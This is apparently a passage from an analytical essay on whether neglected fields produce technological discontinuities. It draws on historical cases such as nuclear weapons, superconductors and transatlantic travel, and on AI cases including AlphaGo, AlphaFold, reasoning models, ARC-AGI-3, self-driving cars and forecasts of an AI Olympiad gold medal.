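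This supports Christiano's claim that progress is smoother in the measures people care about most, but it is weaker evidence about neglected fields, because a well-funded field can have neglected measures. Shipbuilding was a major British industry when Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Its owners never filled its holds and lost money on it for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air during World War I, when every army was spending heavily on artillery, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suspects that such a gun had been possible for some time but nobody had thought it worth building.

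Jumps also tended to come with a change in growth rate. Grace counted 15 trends in which progress sharply changed speed at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a discontinuity. This was a quick count, and patchy data may explain some of the overlap. If the pattern is real, though, a jump often signals faster progress to come.

That fits better with a new approach overtaking an old one, or with money that keeps arriving, than with a single burst of spending that used up a field's cheap improvements. After such a burst, we would expect progress to slow down. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) gives an example. In 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, and by 1960 it was 5 million times as powerful. The pyramids are an exception. The Egyptians raised the height record from 13 metres to 146.5 metres in about a century,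 and then nobody built anything taller for almost 4,000 years.

### How neglected were the fields that jumped?

One of Grace's open questions is whether trends jump less when people put more effort into improving them. AI Impacts didn't test this, so the best available evidence is how much people had invested before each jump.

Nuclear weapons research looks like a very good example of a neglected field. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to about twice as powerful. Physicists mostly began to think nuclear weapons were plausible around 1939. The United States then spent about $23 billion, in 2018 prices, on the Manhattan Project and had working bombs by 1945.

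But money seems to explain the date of the jump better than its size. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, points out that nuclear reactions typically involve about 100,000 times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, and that a bomb doesn't explode at all without enough uranium or plutonium to sustain a chain reaction. If people had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and spent a little on them every year, they would have had no nuclear weapons for a long time and then very powerful ones.

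A commenter replied that weak nuclear weapons are possible. The United States later built one, the Davy Crockett, that exploded with the force of about ten tons of TNT. This shows that nuclear weapons need not be enormously powerful, but the jump was in power per kilogram. The Davy Crockett's warhead weighed about 23 kilograms, so it was still roughly 400 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

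The prospect of a jump may also have caused the surge in spending. If a technology works only on a large scale, a government has no reason to spend a little on it each year. It will spend almost nothing until the project looks worthwhile, and then a great deal. The surge and the jump will coincide even if a slower programme would have produced a jump of the same size.

Nuclear weapons didn't clearly make explosions cheaper, either. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that an extra bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, in 2014 prices, while a ton of TNT had cost about $10,500 in 1920. Including development, the cost of the bombs rises to $111,000 per ton. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, took this as some support for the idea that people search hard for small improvements in whatever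 they care about, which makes progress smoother. But air forces also have to deliver their explosives. The largest American bomber of the time could carry about ten tons, so matching one 20,000-ton bomb would have taken about 2,000 flights. Grace acknowledged that the full cost of bombing a city may have changed much more abruptly than the cost of the explosives.

High-temperature superconductors are a better example of neglect. Physicists discovered superconductivity in 1911, and for decades they raised the record temperature mainly by trying new metals and alloys. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* notes that the standard theory seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, or −243 °C. In 1983 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller turned to ceramic oxides, a class of materials few people had searched. Three years later they found one that superconducted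 at 35 kelvin, 12 degrees above the old record.

This discovery attracted other researchers, who by 1987 had found a related ceramic that worked at 93 kelvin, which produced the 140-year jump. Within a few more years the record passed 130 kelvin. Grace guesses that there were many less impressive ceramics of the same kind. If so, a steady search that began decades earlier might well have found some of those first and raised the record in smaller steps. Superconductivity was an established field, so this is also an example of a neglected approach within a larger field.

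### Jumps in well-funded fields

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic came after heavy investment in both ships and aeroplanes. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes* reports that steamships cut the crossing from more than ten days in the late 1830s to about six by the 1870s. Between 1841 and 1909, the record average speed rose from 11 to 26 knots, or about 0.22 knots a year. In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across at 106 knots. Ships would have taken about 360 years to gain the extra 80 knots at the old rate. Subtracting the ten years since the 1909 record leaves a discontinuity of about 350 years, or only about 100 if the earlier trend is treated as exponential.

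Aviation was not a neglected field by then. Bowen and Rodrigue, in their history of air transport, write that the First World War strongly spurred the development of better aircraft. The war also left thousands of surplus aeroplanes and unemployed pilots. Alcock and Brown flew a modified bomber, and several other teams were competing with them for a large newspaper prize.

Aeroplanes hadn't suddenly become much faster, either. The Wright brothers' *Flyer* could reach about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the speed of the fastest liner six years later. Aeroplanes kept improving, but their speed didn't count towards the Atlantic record until they could fly the 1,600 miles or so across the ocean. Then 16 years of progress appeared in the record all at once. The general airspeed record jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress only once between 1903 and 1976, in 1956.

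Intercontinental missiles are a similar case. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that the Soviet R-7 travelled at about 10,000 knots in 1957, when the fastest aeroplane to have crossed the Atlantic had averaged 288. The missile's speed is uncertain, but any ballistic missile that crossed the ocean would have caused a jump. Such a missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on how fast it is going when its engines stop. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the greatest range is

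range = (launch speed)² ÷ g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A missile slow enough to be less than a century ahead of the trend would have had a horizontal speed below about 2,300 knots, and would have landed within 300 kilometres. Even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots.

Governments had been spending heavily on rockets for more than a decade by then. Germany fired its V-2 rockets in the Second World War. A large Soviet missile programme and the American project that led to the Atlas missile both began in 1946, according to RussianSpaceWeb, a site on the history of spaceflight. Grace thinks someone who followed the steady improvement of rockets could have predicted the jump.

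The transatlantic telegraph is harder to classify. The first cable failed after about a month, and its main promoter, Cyrus Field, couldn't raise enough money for another attempt until 1864. More investment would probably have brought a lasting connection sooner, but it wouldn't have made the jump in speed much smaller. Even a poor telegraph could deliver a short message far faster than a ship, which took more than a week. The first cable was so slow, though, that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

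### Computer chess

Progress in computer chess was smooth. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses data from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware and rates them from the results. The best program's rating rose roughly in a straight line from 1984 to 2018, and no single jump equaled ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. The most noticeable jump, equal to four years of progress, came in 2008, when the association introduced faster computers and a much stronger program, Rybka 3, at about the same time.

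A new method didn't break the trend in chess ratings either. After AlphaZero taught itself chess, other programmers built LC0, a similar neural-network program. Adrien (2024) reports that LC0 was rated 3,582 on the Swedish list, against 3,586 for the more conventional Stockfish, and describes the long-run rise in ratings as linear. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) continues the record to 2023, mainly from the same list.

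Chess had attracted attention since at least 1950 or so, when Alan Turing and Claude Shannon were using it to think about machine intelligence. But individuals and small teams wrote many of the best programs, so steady work by a modest number of people may be enough to make progress smooth. The Swedish list also leaves out special-purpose machines such as IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997. It would therefore miss a jump that a large company achieved by building better hardware.

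Particle accelerators and transatlantic communication cables are better evidence that expensive fields progress smoothly. Both have received large budgets for decades, and AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years in particle energy or cable capacity. But most of the jumps in transatlantic speed also came in expensive fields, so a large budget doesn't guarantee smooth progress in every measure.

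### A less selective sample

Later in 2020, the forecaster Nuño Sempere looked for discontinuities in the histories of 50 technologies in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. To try to avoid picking technologies because they had jumped, he used a Wikipedia list whose editors probably weren't thinking about discontinuities. He judged that 19 had at least one discontinuity, 13 might have, and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the technologies, and guessed that about four would meet AI Impacts' standard for large and robust discontinuities.

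That would be 8%, a quarter of AI Impacts' 32%. An AI Impacts researcher found seven technologies that the group had studied and Sempere had marked as plausible big jumps. Three of the seven had met the group's standard, and applying that ratio to Sempere's 24% gives about 10%. These estimates suggest that the selection of cases inflated AI Impacts' figure a good deal, although a technology and a single trend aren't quite the same thing.

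Sempere's list is fairer, but his measurements are much rougher. He mostly read the Wikipedia article on each technology and used his own judgement, and he warned that his interest in discontinuities might lead him to see too many. Without a fixed measure, it is also easy to mistake a rapid change in use for a rapid improvement. For example, sales of a new fuel can rise quickly while the cost of heating a house falls only slowly.

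Sempere found big jumps in 24% of narrow technologies and 24% of broad ones, although they should be more common in narrow ones if averaging makes progress smoother in large fields. The comparison is weak, however, because a broad technology has more parts in which he could notice a jump.

One commenter doubted that smooth graphs matter at all, because Europeans developed large ships gradually, but the ships arrived suddenly from the Aztecs' point of view. This is a reason not to treat smooth progress as safe, but it doesn't affect Christiano's claim that investment makes progress smoother, which is what he wanted history to support.

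### Does low investment make jumps more likely?

The speed record for crossing the Atlantic allows a rough comparison between periods of more and less attention. Between 1841 and 1909, shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest passenger liner, and the largest discontinuity was ten years. After the first flight, crossing the Atlantic quickly was less of a goal in itself, and the record had four discontinuities of between 19 and 25 years. AI Impacts says this weakly supports a link between jumps and lack of attention. The evidence does seem weak, because the records from the Blue Riband years are much more complete and later aircraft designers had far more money than the shipbuilders.

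The same pattern may also appear over time. Of the nine events since 1900 that Grace counts as robust, including some that represented less than a century of progress, seven had happened by 1960. The world has spent far more on research since then, yet large surprises don't seem to have become more common. But AI Impacts didn't choose its trends systematically enough for the dates to be strong evidence.

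Radar is probably a clearer example than nuclear weapons of money speeding up a neglected technology. Researchers had studied related phenomena since 1887, but progress became very rapid when governments paid for several parallel efforts during the Second World War. Each version was somewhat better than the last, so no obvious threshold would have forced a jump. Sempere counts the whole episode as a discontinuity, but on a finer timescale it may have been a change in growth rate.

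I think the record supports a modest version of the neglect argument. Lack of earlier work plausibly made the jump in superconductors larger, and sudden funding plausibly explains how fast radar progressed. Thresholds explain the Atlantic flight and the intercontinental missile much better than neglect does, and physics explains most of the nuclear jump's size. A forecaster who looked only at budgets would have missed several of the largest discontinuities in the collection.

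The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of data on neglected fields that never jumped. If a poorly funded field made no progress for fifty years, nobody would have suggested it to AI Impacts. Even if seven of the ten largest jumps had come from neglected fields, that wouldn't show that neglected fields are more likely to jump if 70% of all fields were neglected. A proper test would choose fields by how much people had spent on them at some past date and follow all of them, including those that received a sudden increase in funding and still made little progress.

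## What happened when large laboratories entered small AI fields?

AI research comes closer to such a test, because large laboratories have entered several small fields and left records of their staff, computing power and scores. In Go, protein structure prediction and the training of language models to reason, performance moved ahead of its old trend by about one to more than ten years, depending on the case and how one draws the trend. Self-driving cars received far more money but improved gradually. The sample is still biased, because people mostly remember the laboratories that succeeded.

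### Go

Christiano draws on AlphaGo for his claim that progress can jump by a few years when a large laboratory takes over from a lone programmer. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016.

Computer Go was a small field before DeepMind entered it. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, a few amateurs wrote the first programs, and from about 1990 more people worked on them full time, increasingly in teams. They used modest hardware, and one event in November 2014 was played on two-core laptops. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) found no earlier program that ran on more than about 36 ordinary processors, although one from Facebook, built by one or two people, also used 64 graphics chips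 (GPUs). DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo and ran it on 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs against Fan Hui.

Researchers usually measure a Go program's strength by its Elo rating, which they calculate from game results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about three quarters of their games. Christiano estimated that the best programs had been gaining about 200 points a year.

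| Program | Date | Main hardware during play | Elo rating | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | about 2012 | a few dozen processors | about 1,900 | – |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 | 3 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | 5 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | 10 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | 11 |

TPUs are chips that Google designs for neural networks. The AlphaGo ratings come from a tournament that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The rough figure for Crazy Stone, a leading earlier program, comes from a chart in Silver and Hassabis's *AlphaGo Zero* (2017). The last column uses Christiano's assumption that Crazy Stone's level was the state of the art in 2012. If nobody had passed that level by 2015, every figure in the column rises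 by three years.

Christiano's "few years" therefore fits the version that beat Fan Hui, but not the versions that followed. In a published discussion with colleagues, he first put the whole jump at five or six years, then recalculated it in Elo points. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the 2012 level, or 16 years of progress in five years. He subtracted at least two years for better hardware, and some more because ratings exaggerate gains when programs mostly play related programs. He concluded that AlphaGo Zero was about ten years ahead of schedule, which is just enough for a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard.

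Christiano had begun by counting in handicap stones, which made Yudkowsky suspect that somebody had picked, in hindsight, a measure that made progress seem predictable. Christiano answered that his "stone" was only a fixed number of Elo points, and that the graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

Hardware explains much of the first jump. The smallest version of AlphaGo that DeepMind tested, with 48 processors and one GPU, was rated about 2,200, and Brundage judged it only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone. The largest version, with 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs, was rated well over 3,000. At the earlier rate of progress, the gain from the extra hardware alone would have taken at least four years.

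The same money would have achieved much less a decade earlier. According to computer-go.info, faster processors hardly improved Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, until a new search method let programs use the extra power. But a field's potential jump can also grow as hardware improves, even while nobody is working on it. Brundage argued that if DeepMind had started 10 or 20 years later with the same algorithms, better hardware might have taken its program from amateur to superhuman in one leap.

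The second jump came mainly from better methods. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine and learned entirely by playing itself, whereas earlier versions had started from human games. Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of neural network added more than 600 Elo points, and that merging AlphaGo's two networks into one added about 600 more. But a lone programmer could hardly have afforded the training. In its first three days the program played 4.9 million games against itself, at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 200 moves, that would take about 1,500 machines playing without a break.

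AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui surprised many experts. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, wrote that people had expected such a win to be at least a decade away. Yet in 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had predicted superhuman Go in four years by extending the existing trend, and he was only one year too early. Other programs were also improving quickly just before DeepMind's announcement. Facebook's had gained two or three amateur ranks within a few months by using neural networks. Extending the trend gave roughly the right date for overtaking humans, but it did not predict how far ahead DeepMind would be two years later.

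Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from the same facts, arguing in a September 2021 chat with Christiano that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go despite containing little that was new to AI. Other companies were spending billions on better software, but no other team of about 15 people with a large company's hardware was building a system like AlphaGo, so the industry's size did not make progress in Go smoother. On inputs, though, Christiano seems to have the better explanation, since the field was cheap to enter and DeepMind brought far more people and machines to it than anyone had before.

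### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had tried for decades to predict the shape from the sequence. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have given teams protein sequences and asked them to predict shapes that other laboratories have measured but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction puts close to the right place. The organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable with a laboratory measurement.

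The field had more researchers than computer Go. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who worked on the problem, wrote after the 2018 contest that dozens of academic groups had pursued it for decades, with researchers probably numbering in the low hundreds. DeepMind's team had about ten people. AlQuraishi blamed the way universities split researchers into small competing groups, and he criticized drug companies even more harshly, which had much more to gain from a solution than Google did.

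DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, its 2020 entry, for a few weeks on hardware that it compared to 100 to 200 GPUs, so overwhelming computing power does not explain its win either. The most expensive input was the training data, about 170,000 protein structures that were already in a public archive. The archive's staff put the average cost of determining a structure again at about $100,000, so replacing the collection would cost around $17 billion. If one counts the money spent on measuring structures, predicting them was not a neglected field, but it had lacked a single well-organised team of machine-learning engineers.

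The best team's median score on the hardest proteins, those with no known relative to use as a template, was about 40 in 2016. The first AlphaFold scored 58.9 in 2018, compared with 52.5 for the next-best team. DeepMind then almost completely redesigned the system, and in 2020 AlphaFold 2 scored 87.0 on these proteins and 92.4 across all proteins.

How many years of progress this represents depends almost entirely on the trend one compares it with.

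| Trend before AlphaFold 2 | Points a year | AlphaFold 2's lead over the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Best score, 2016 to 2018 | 9.5 | 1 year |
| Best score in 2016 to the runner-up's score in 2018 | 6.3 | 3.5 years |
| A slow rise up to 2016, assumed here to be 1 point a year | 1 | 43 years |

The 3.5-year estimate is probably the most useful for judging what DeepMind's entry changed, because it compares AlphaFold 2 with the pace of other teams, which were also speeding up. The runners-up in 2018 also used neural networks to estimate the distances between amino acids, so part of the gain since 2016 came from a method that was spreading through the field. The 43-year estimate describes how large the jump would have seemed to someone who had watched the field since the 1990s but ignored the latest contest.

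AlphaFold 2 was one of Yudkowsky's examples of a prototype that shocked the experts in its field. He thought each part of it probably had a precedent, and that DeepMind's advantage was knowing how to combine so many. Christiano said he didn't know how many people had worked on the problem, and guessed that the result had little economic value. Its scientific value soon became clear. DeepMind released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

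DeepMind's lead was brief. In the summer of 2021, a university group led by David Baker published a program that came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, after DeepMind had outlined its approach. DeepMind didn't enter the 2022 contest, where most leading teams built on AlphaFold 2. Scores on the contest's old measure were already near the maximum, so they couldn't have jumped by the same amount again.

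### Teaching language models to reason

In 2024 AI companies found a method that their own crowded industry had neglected. A language model first learns by predicting vast amounts of text, a stage called pre-training. Developers can then give it difficult problems, let it write out long chains of reasoning, and strengthen whatever habits lead to correct answers. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that AlphaGo Zero used. OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, was the first well-known model to rely on it heavily. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* notes that o1 did much better than its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, on science and mathematics questions without much more training compute (computing power used for training).

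OpenAI hasn't published what this stage cost, so the best evidence comes from R1, a model with similar scores that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* puts the cost of R1's reinforcement learning at about $1 million, when leading laboratories often spent tens of millions on pre-training a model. That was about 20% of the cost of pre-training R1's base model, but less than 1% of the compute in the largest training runs of the time. Some companies used even less. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning needed under 0.01% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Microsoft had first trained it on examples written by an OpenAI reasoning model, so it benefited partly from OpenAI's investment.

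Spending then rose quickly. OpenAI used ten times as much compute on this stage for o3 as for o1, which it had released four months earlier. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million was still enough for huge gains, and that companies were hurrying to spend hundreds of millions or billions. Companies can afford such fast growth while the stage is small. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of the compute, multiplying it by 100 only roughly doubles the total.

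Progress in general ability shows both a jump and a faster trend. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, the best model before o1 was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130.0 in June 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini reached 136.6 in September and the full o1 reached 142.7 in December. o1 was well under ten years early by either of two estimates. The best score had risen by about 3 points a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and at that rate o1 was 3.7 years early. Models without this training gained 6 points a year over a longer period, which would make o1 1.6 years early.

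The faster trend contributed more to the best score than o1-mini's initial lead did. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. By June 2026, that had added about 14 points more than the slower trend of 6 points a year would have, while o1-mini's initial lead over the slower trend was about 5 points.

Reinforcement learning may not explain all of the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found both a jump and a trend two to three times as fast on three of four measures, but notes that developers made several changes within the same few months. They also let models use much more computing power while answering. The timing doesn't match exactly either, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI previewed o1.

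A method that starts from almost nothing can't keep growing tenfold every few months. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that total training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Growing tenfold every four months means growing a thousandfold a year, so reinforcement learning was catching up with the rest of training by a factor of 250 a year. Starting from R1's level, about 1/170 of the largest runs, the time until it caught up would be

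12 months × log(170) ÷ log(1,000 ÷ 4) ≈ 11 months

After that, compute for reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as total training compute. OpenAI's and DeepSeek's published curves suggest that scores rise with the logarithm of compute, as in the returns model. If so, slowing from thousandfold to fourfold growth a year would cut the yearly gain from extra reinforcement learning to about a fifth of its previous size. Epoch AI expected compute growth to slow by about 2026 and thought that progress in reasoning models might slow too, though better data or algorithms could sustain it.

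In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the recent gains were possible only because companies had started from such a low base. Using OpenAI's charts of results on a mathematics competition, he calculated that using about 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning improves results as much as letting a model use 100 times as much compute while answering. Most future gains would therefore make every answer more expensive.

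Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis. It also cited much smaller experiments in which a better algorithm more than doubled the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. When OpenAI trained o1 and o3, reinforcement learning was still a small part of the total cost, so the company had little reason to make it efficient, as we would expect in a neglected field.

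The slowdown hadn't appeared by the middle of 2026. Epoch AI's index rose by 13.4 points in the eleven months from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 12.5 in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, which is almost the same rate. Better algorithms may have made up for slower growth in compute, or reinforcement learning may have taken longer than expected to catch up. Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* described the laboratories in January 2026 as still concentrating on expanding reinforcement learning. The forecast about compute could be right even though progress has so far been faster than forecast.

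### A test that nobody had prepared for

A new benchmark is neglected almost by definition, because developers have had little time to work on it. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game-like environments without instructions, in which players must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People could solve all of them, but the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had reported 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

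This jump can't be meaningfully measured in years of progress, because there was no earlier trend to compare it with. Test designers also choose tasks that current models fail, so a low starting score on a new test gives little indication of how far behind the models are. If they are just short of the necessary ability, a modest improvement can raise the score enormously.

ARC-AGI-2, an older test in the same series, gives a rough comparison. François Chollet and colleagues, who designed the test, reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it in May 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. Because percentages bunch up near 0 and 100, comparing the odds of success (the score divided by its distance from 100%) is fairer. The odds doubled about every two months on ARC-AGI-2 over that period, and about every month on ARC-AGI-3.

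General progress alone could explain much of this. Two competing companies reached similar scores within the same few months, and at 14 points a year, Epoch AI's index would rise by about 9 points in eight months, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. But effort aimed at the test, or at the skills it requires, probably helped. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, 30 points more than it scored in the standard setup.

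Only one of the four measures in Epoch AI's 2026 study of acceleration showed none. It came from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and doesn't allow outside tools. Developers hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on tasks of that kind. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers automatically. WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the study could have missed a small change there. Still, the result suggests that recent gains are uneven, and that scores rise fastest on tests that resemble what developers are training for.

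ARC-AGI-3 resembles it in one important way, because a game reports automatically whether the player has won. Nobody has published how much the companies spent on preparing for the test, so we can only guess how much of the gain came from targeted effort and how much from general progress. A test on environments that no developer had seen, with the same standard setup, would separate the two better. If scores fell back to a few percent, most of the gain would have been specific to the old environments.

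### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars did improve suddenly while the field was small. In 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across about 140 miles of desert, and the best one drove just over seven miles. In 2005 the prize was $2 million, and five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Most of the teams came from universities and small companies, and many used the first race to find out what went wrong.

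The large sums came later. Google started its project in 2009 and had spent about $1.1 billion on it by the end of 2015, according to a document that emerged in a lawsuit. *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that the industry had spent about $100 billion by October 2022.

California required companies testing self-driving cars to report how often a human driver had to take over from the software. The figures for Google's project, which became Waymo in 2016, give a rough record of its progress.

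| Year | Miles per human intervention |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,200 |
| 2016 | 5,100 |
| 2017 | 5,600 |
| 2018 | 11,000 |
| 2019 | 13,000 |
| 2020 | 30,000 |
| 2021 | 8,000 |

The distance driven between interventions grew about 24-fold in five years, an impressive but fairly gradual increase. Even the rise in 2020 put it less than two years ahead of the trend since 2016, and that lead disappeared the next year, when Waymo did much more of its testing on San Francisco's busy streets. Companies chose where to drive and had some freedom over which interventions to report, so small differences mean little, but a sudden jump equal to ten years of progress would probably still show in these figures.

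Several investors gave up on self-driving cars before the technology paid off. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis of its subsidiary Cruise in 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. Waymo kept going, and its paid rides rose from about 10,000 a week in the summer of 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. Someone who followed only passenger numbers would have seen a sudden takeoff, although the technology had been improving slowly for more than a decade. Yudkowsky had explained in 2021 that use can lag this far behind ability because a car that copes with only 99% of situations on the road is worth almost nothing.

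The pace of investment explains part of the contrast with Go. DeepMind multiplied the people and machines working on Go within about two years, while spending on self-driving cars built up over more than ten. For such a gradual buildup, the logarithmic rule predicts faster progress but no sudden jump. Self-driving developers also couldn't gather experience as easily. A Go program can play millions of games in three days and learn from every loss. In 2020 Waymo's test cars drove about 630,000 miles in California and needed a human to intervene only 21 times. Simulators helped, but engineers still had to find the rare mistakes on real roads, and as the cars improved, finding each new mistake took more miles of driving.

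## What did forecasters expect of machine mathematics, and what happened?

Both sides of the takeoff debate wrote down numerical forecasts for machine mathematics years before the result, which they had not done for Go or self-driving cars. In late 2021 Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave it 8%, although he knew that the field had received little money and could advance quickly. AI reached gold level in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by a factor of two, but a surge of money is only one possible reason it happened so soon.

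The Olympiad is an annual contest for students who haven't started university. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems, and they must write complete proofs. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42, and roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold.

### The 2021 forecasts

Christiano first guessed that an Olympiad gold medal was well over five years away. He meant to extrapolate from the scores of GPT-f, an early language model for proving theorems, and allowed for perhaps a hundredfold of easy gains before theorem proving caught up with other uses of language models. His median guess was that in five years programs would solve 10% of the problems on the Olympiad's shortlist, from which the organisers choose the final six, leaving out geometry and one type of inequality because both suit machines.

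Yudkowsky thought theorem proving had a lot of unused potential. The existing algorithms seemed odd to him, and he suspected that the field needed more money and an idea as important as AlphaGo's combination of neural networks and search. He said he wouldn't be at all surprised by shocking results in 2023 and a gold medal in 2024. Christiano put the chance of a gold medal by 2024 at 1%, soon raised it to 2%, and put the chance of one by the end of 2025 at less than 4%.

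A commenter then mentioned that Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, gave about 8% for 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky doubled the 8% for his own forecast. The two forecasts are for slightly different events, because Metaculus required the developers to release their AI publicly before the contest and Yudkowsky didn't.

Christiano, who had been at the Olympiad in 2008, then read through the ten contests from 2011 to 2020 and imagined how a very good theorem prover would have done. Gold looked unlikely in four, difficult but possible in four, and plausible in two. He had underestimated how often four solved problems are enough for gold. There were also four contests left before the deadline. If one contest in five suits machines, as two of these ten seemed to, the chance that at least one of the remaining four would suit them was 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%.

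He therefore doubled his own estimate to 8%. He also gave a 4% chance to solving the hardest problem in any contest from 2022 to 2025, a feat he hoped would depend less on an easy set of problems.

### How did low investment enter the forecast?

Yudkowsky worried that if AI won gold early, Christiano could use neglect as an excuse. Christiano could say the result was no surprise because researchers had been using models with 700 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and nobody had yet paid for one with 70 billion.

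Christiano agreed that theorem proving had received so little investment that the computing power used for it could grow by several orders of magnitude, and that many easy improvements probably remained. He thought the two together could produce huge progress, but not a gold medal within a few years. His forecast was a fair test because he had already allowed for the field's neglect.

Low investment also made him less confident, because the field had hardly any trend to extend and few benchmarks that people were working on. He said he might become much more confident if spending rose from $1 million to $1 billion and researchers made the easy improvements but still weren't close to gold. Further progress would then be easier to predict.

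The logarithmic rule gives a rough idea of what a thousandfold rise could buy. Suppose the field's total funding had been growing by 50% a year:

years of progress at the old rate = log(1,000) ÷ log(1.5) ≈ 17

The Metaculus median was 18 years away, so on this assumption a sudden rise of that size would have produced nearly 18 years of progress without any new idea. If total funding had been doubling every year, the same rise would have produced only ten years' worth. The rule doesn't establish which figure is right, or whether anyone would spend the money. Given this uncertainty, 4% looks too low even for someone who shares Christiano's view of neglected fields.

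### From silver to full marks

In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together solved four International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold (*AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

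According to Epoch AI, four complete solutions would have earned gold in three of the ten contests before 2025.

A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved the same five problems and scored 35 points, just enough for gold. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google's model read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, and that Olympiad officials graded them. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's work. Christiano confirmed that the event he had given an 8% chance had happened.

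Neither company had released its winning model. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests language models on contest problems they can't have seen in training, found that the models then available scored below 40% on the same six problems. The event that Metaculus had put at 8% required a public model, so it didn't happen in 2025.

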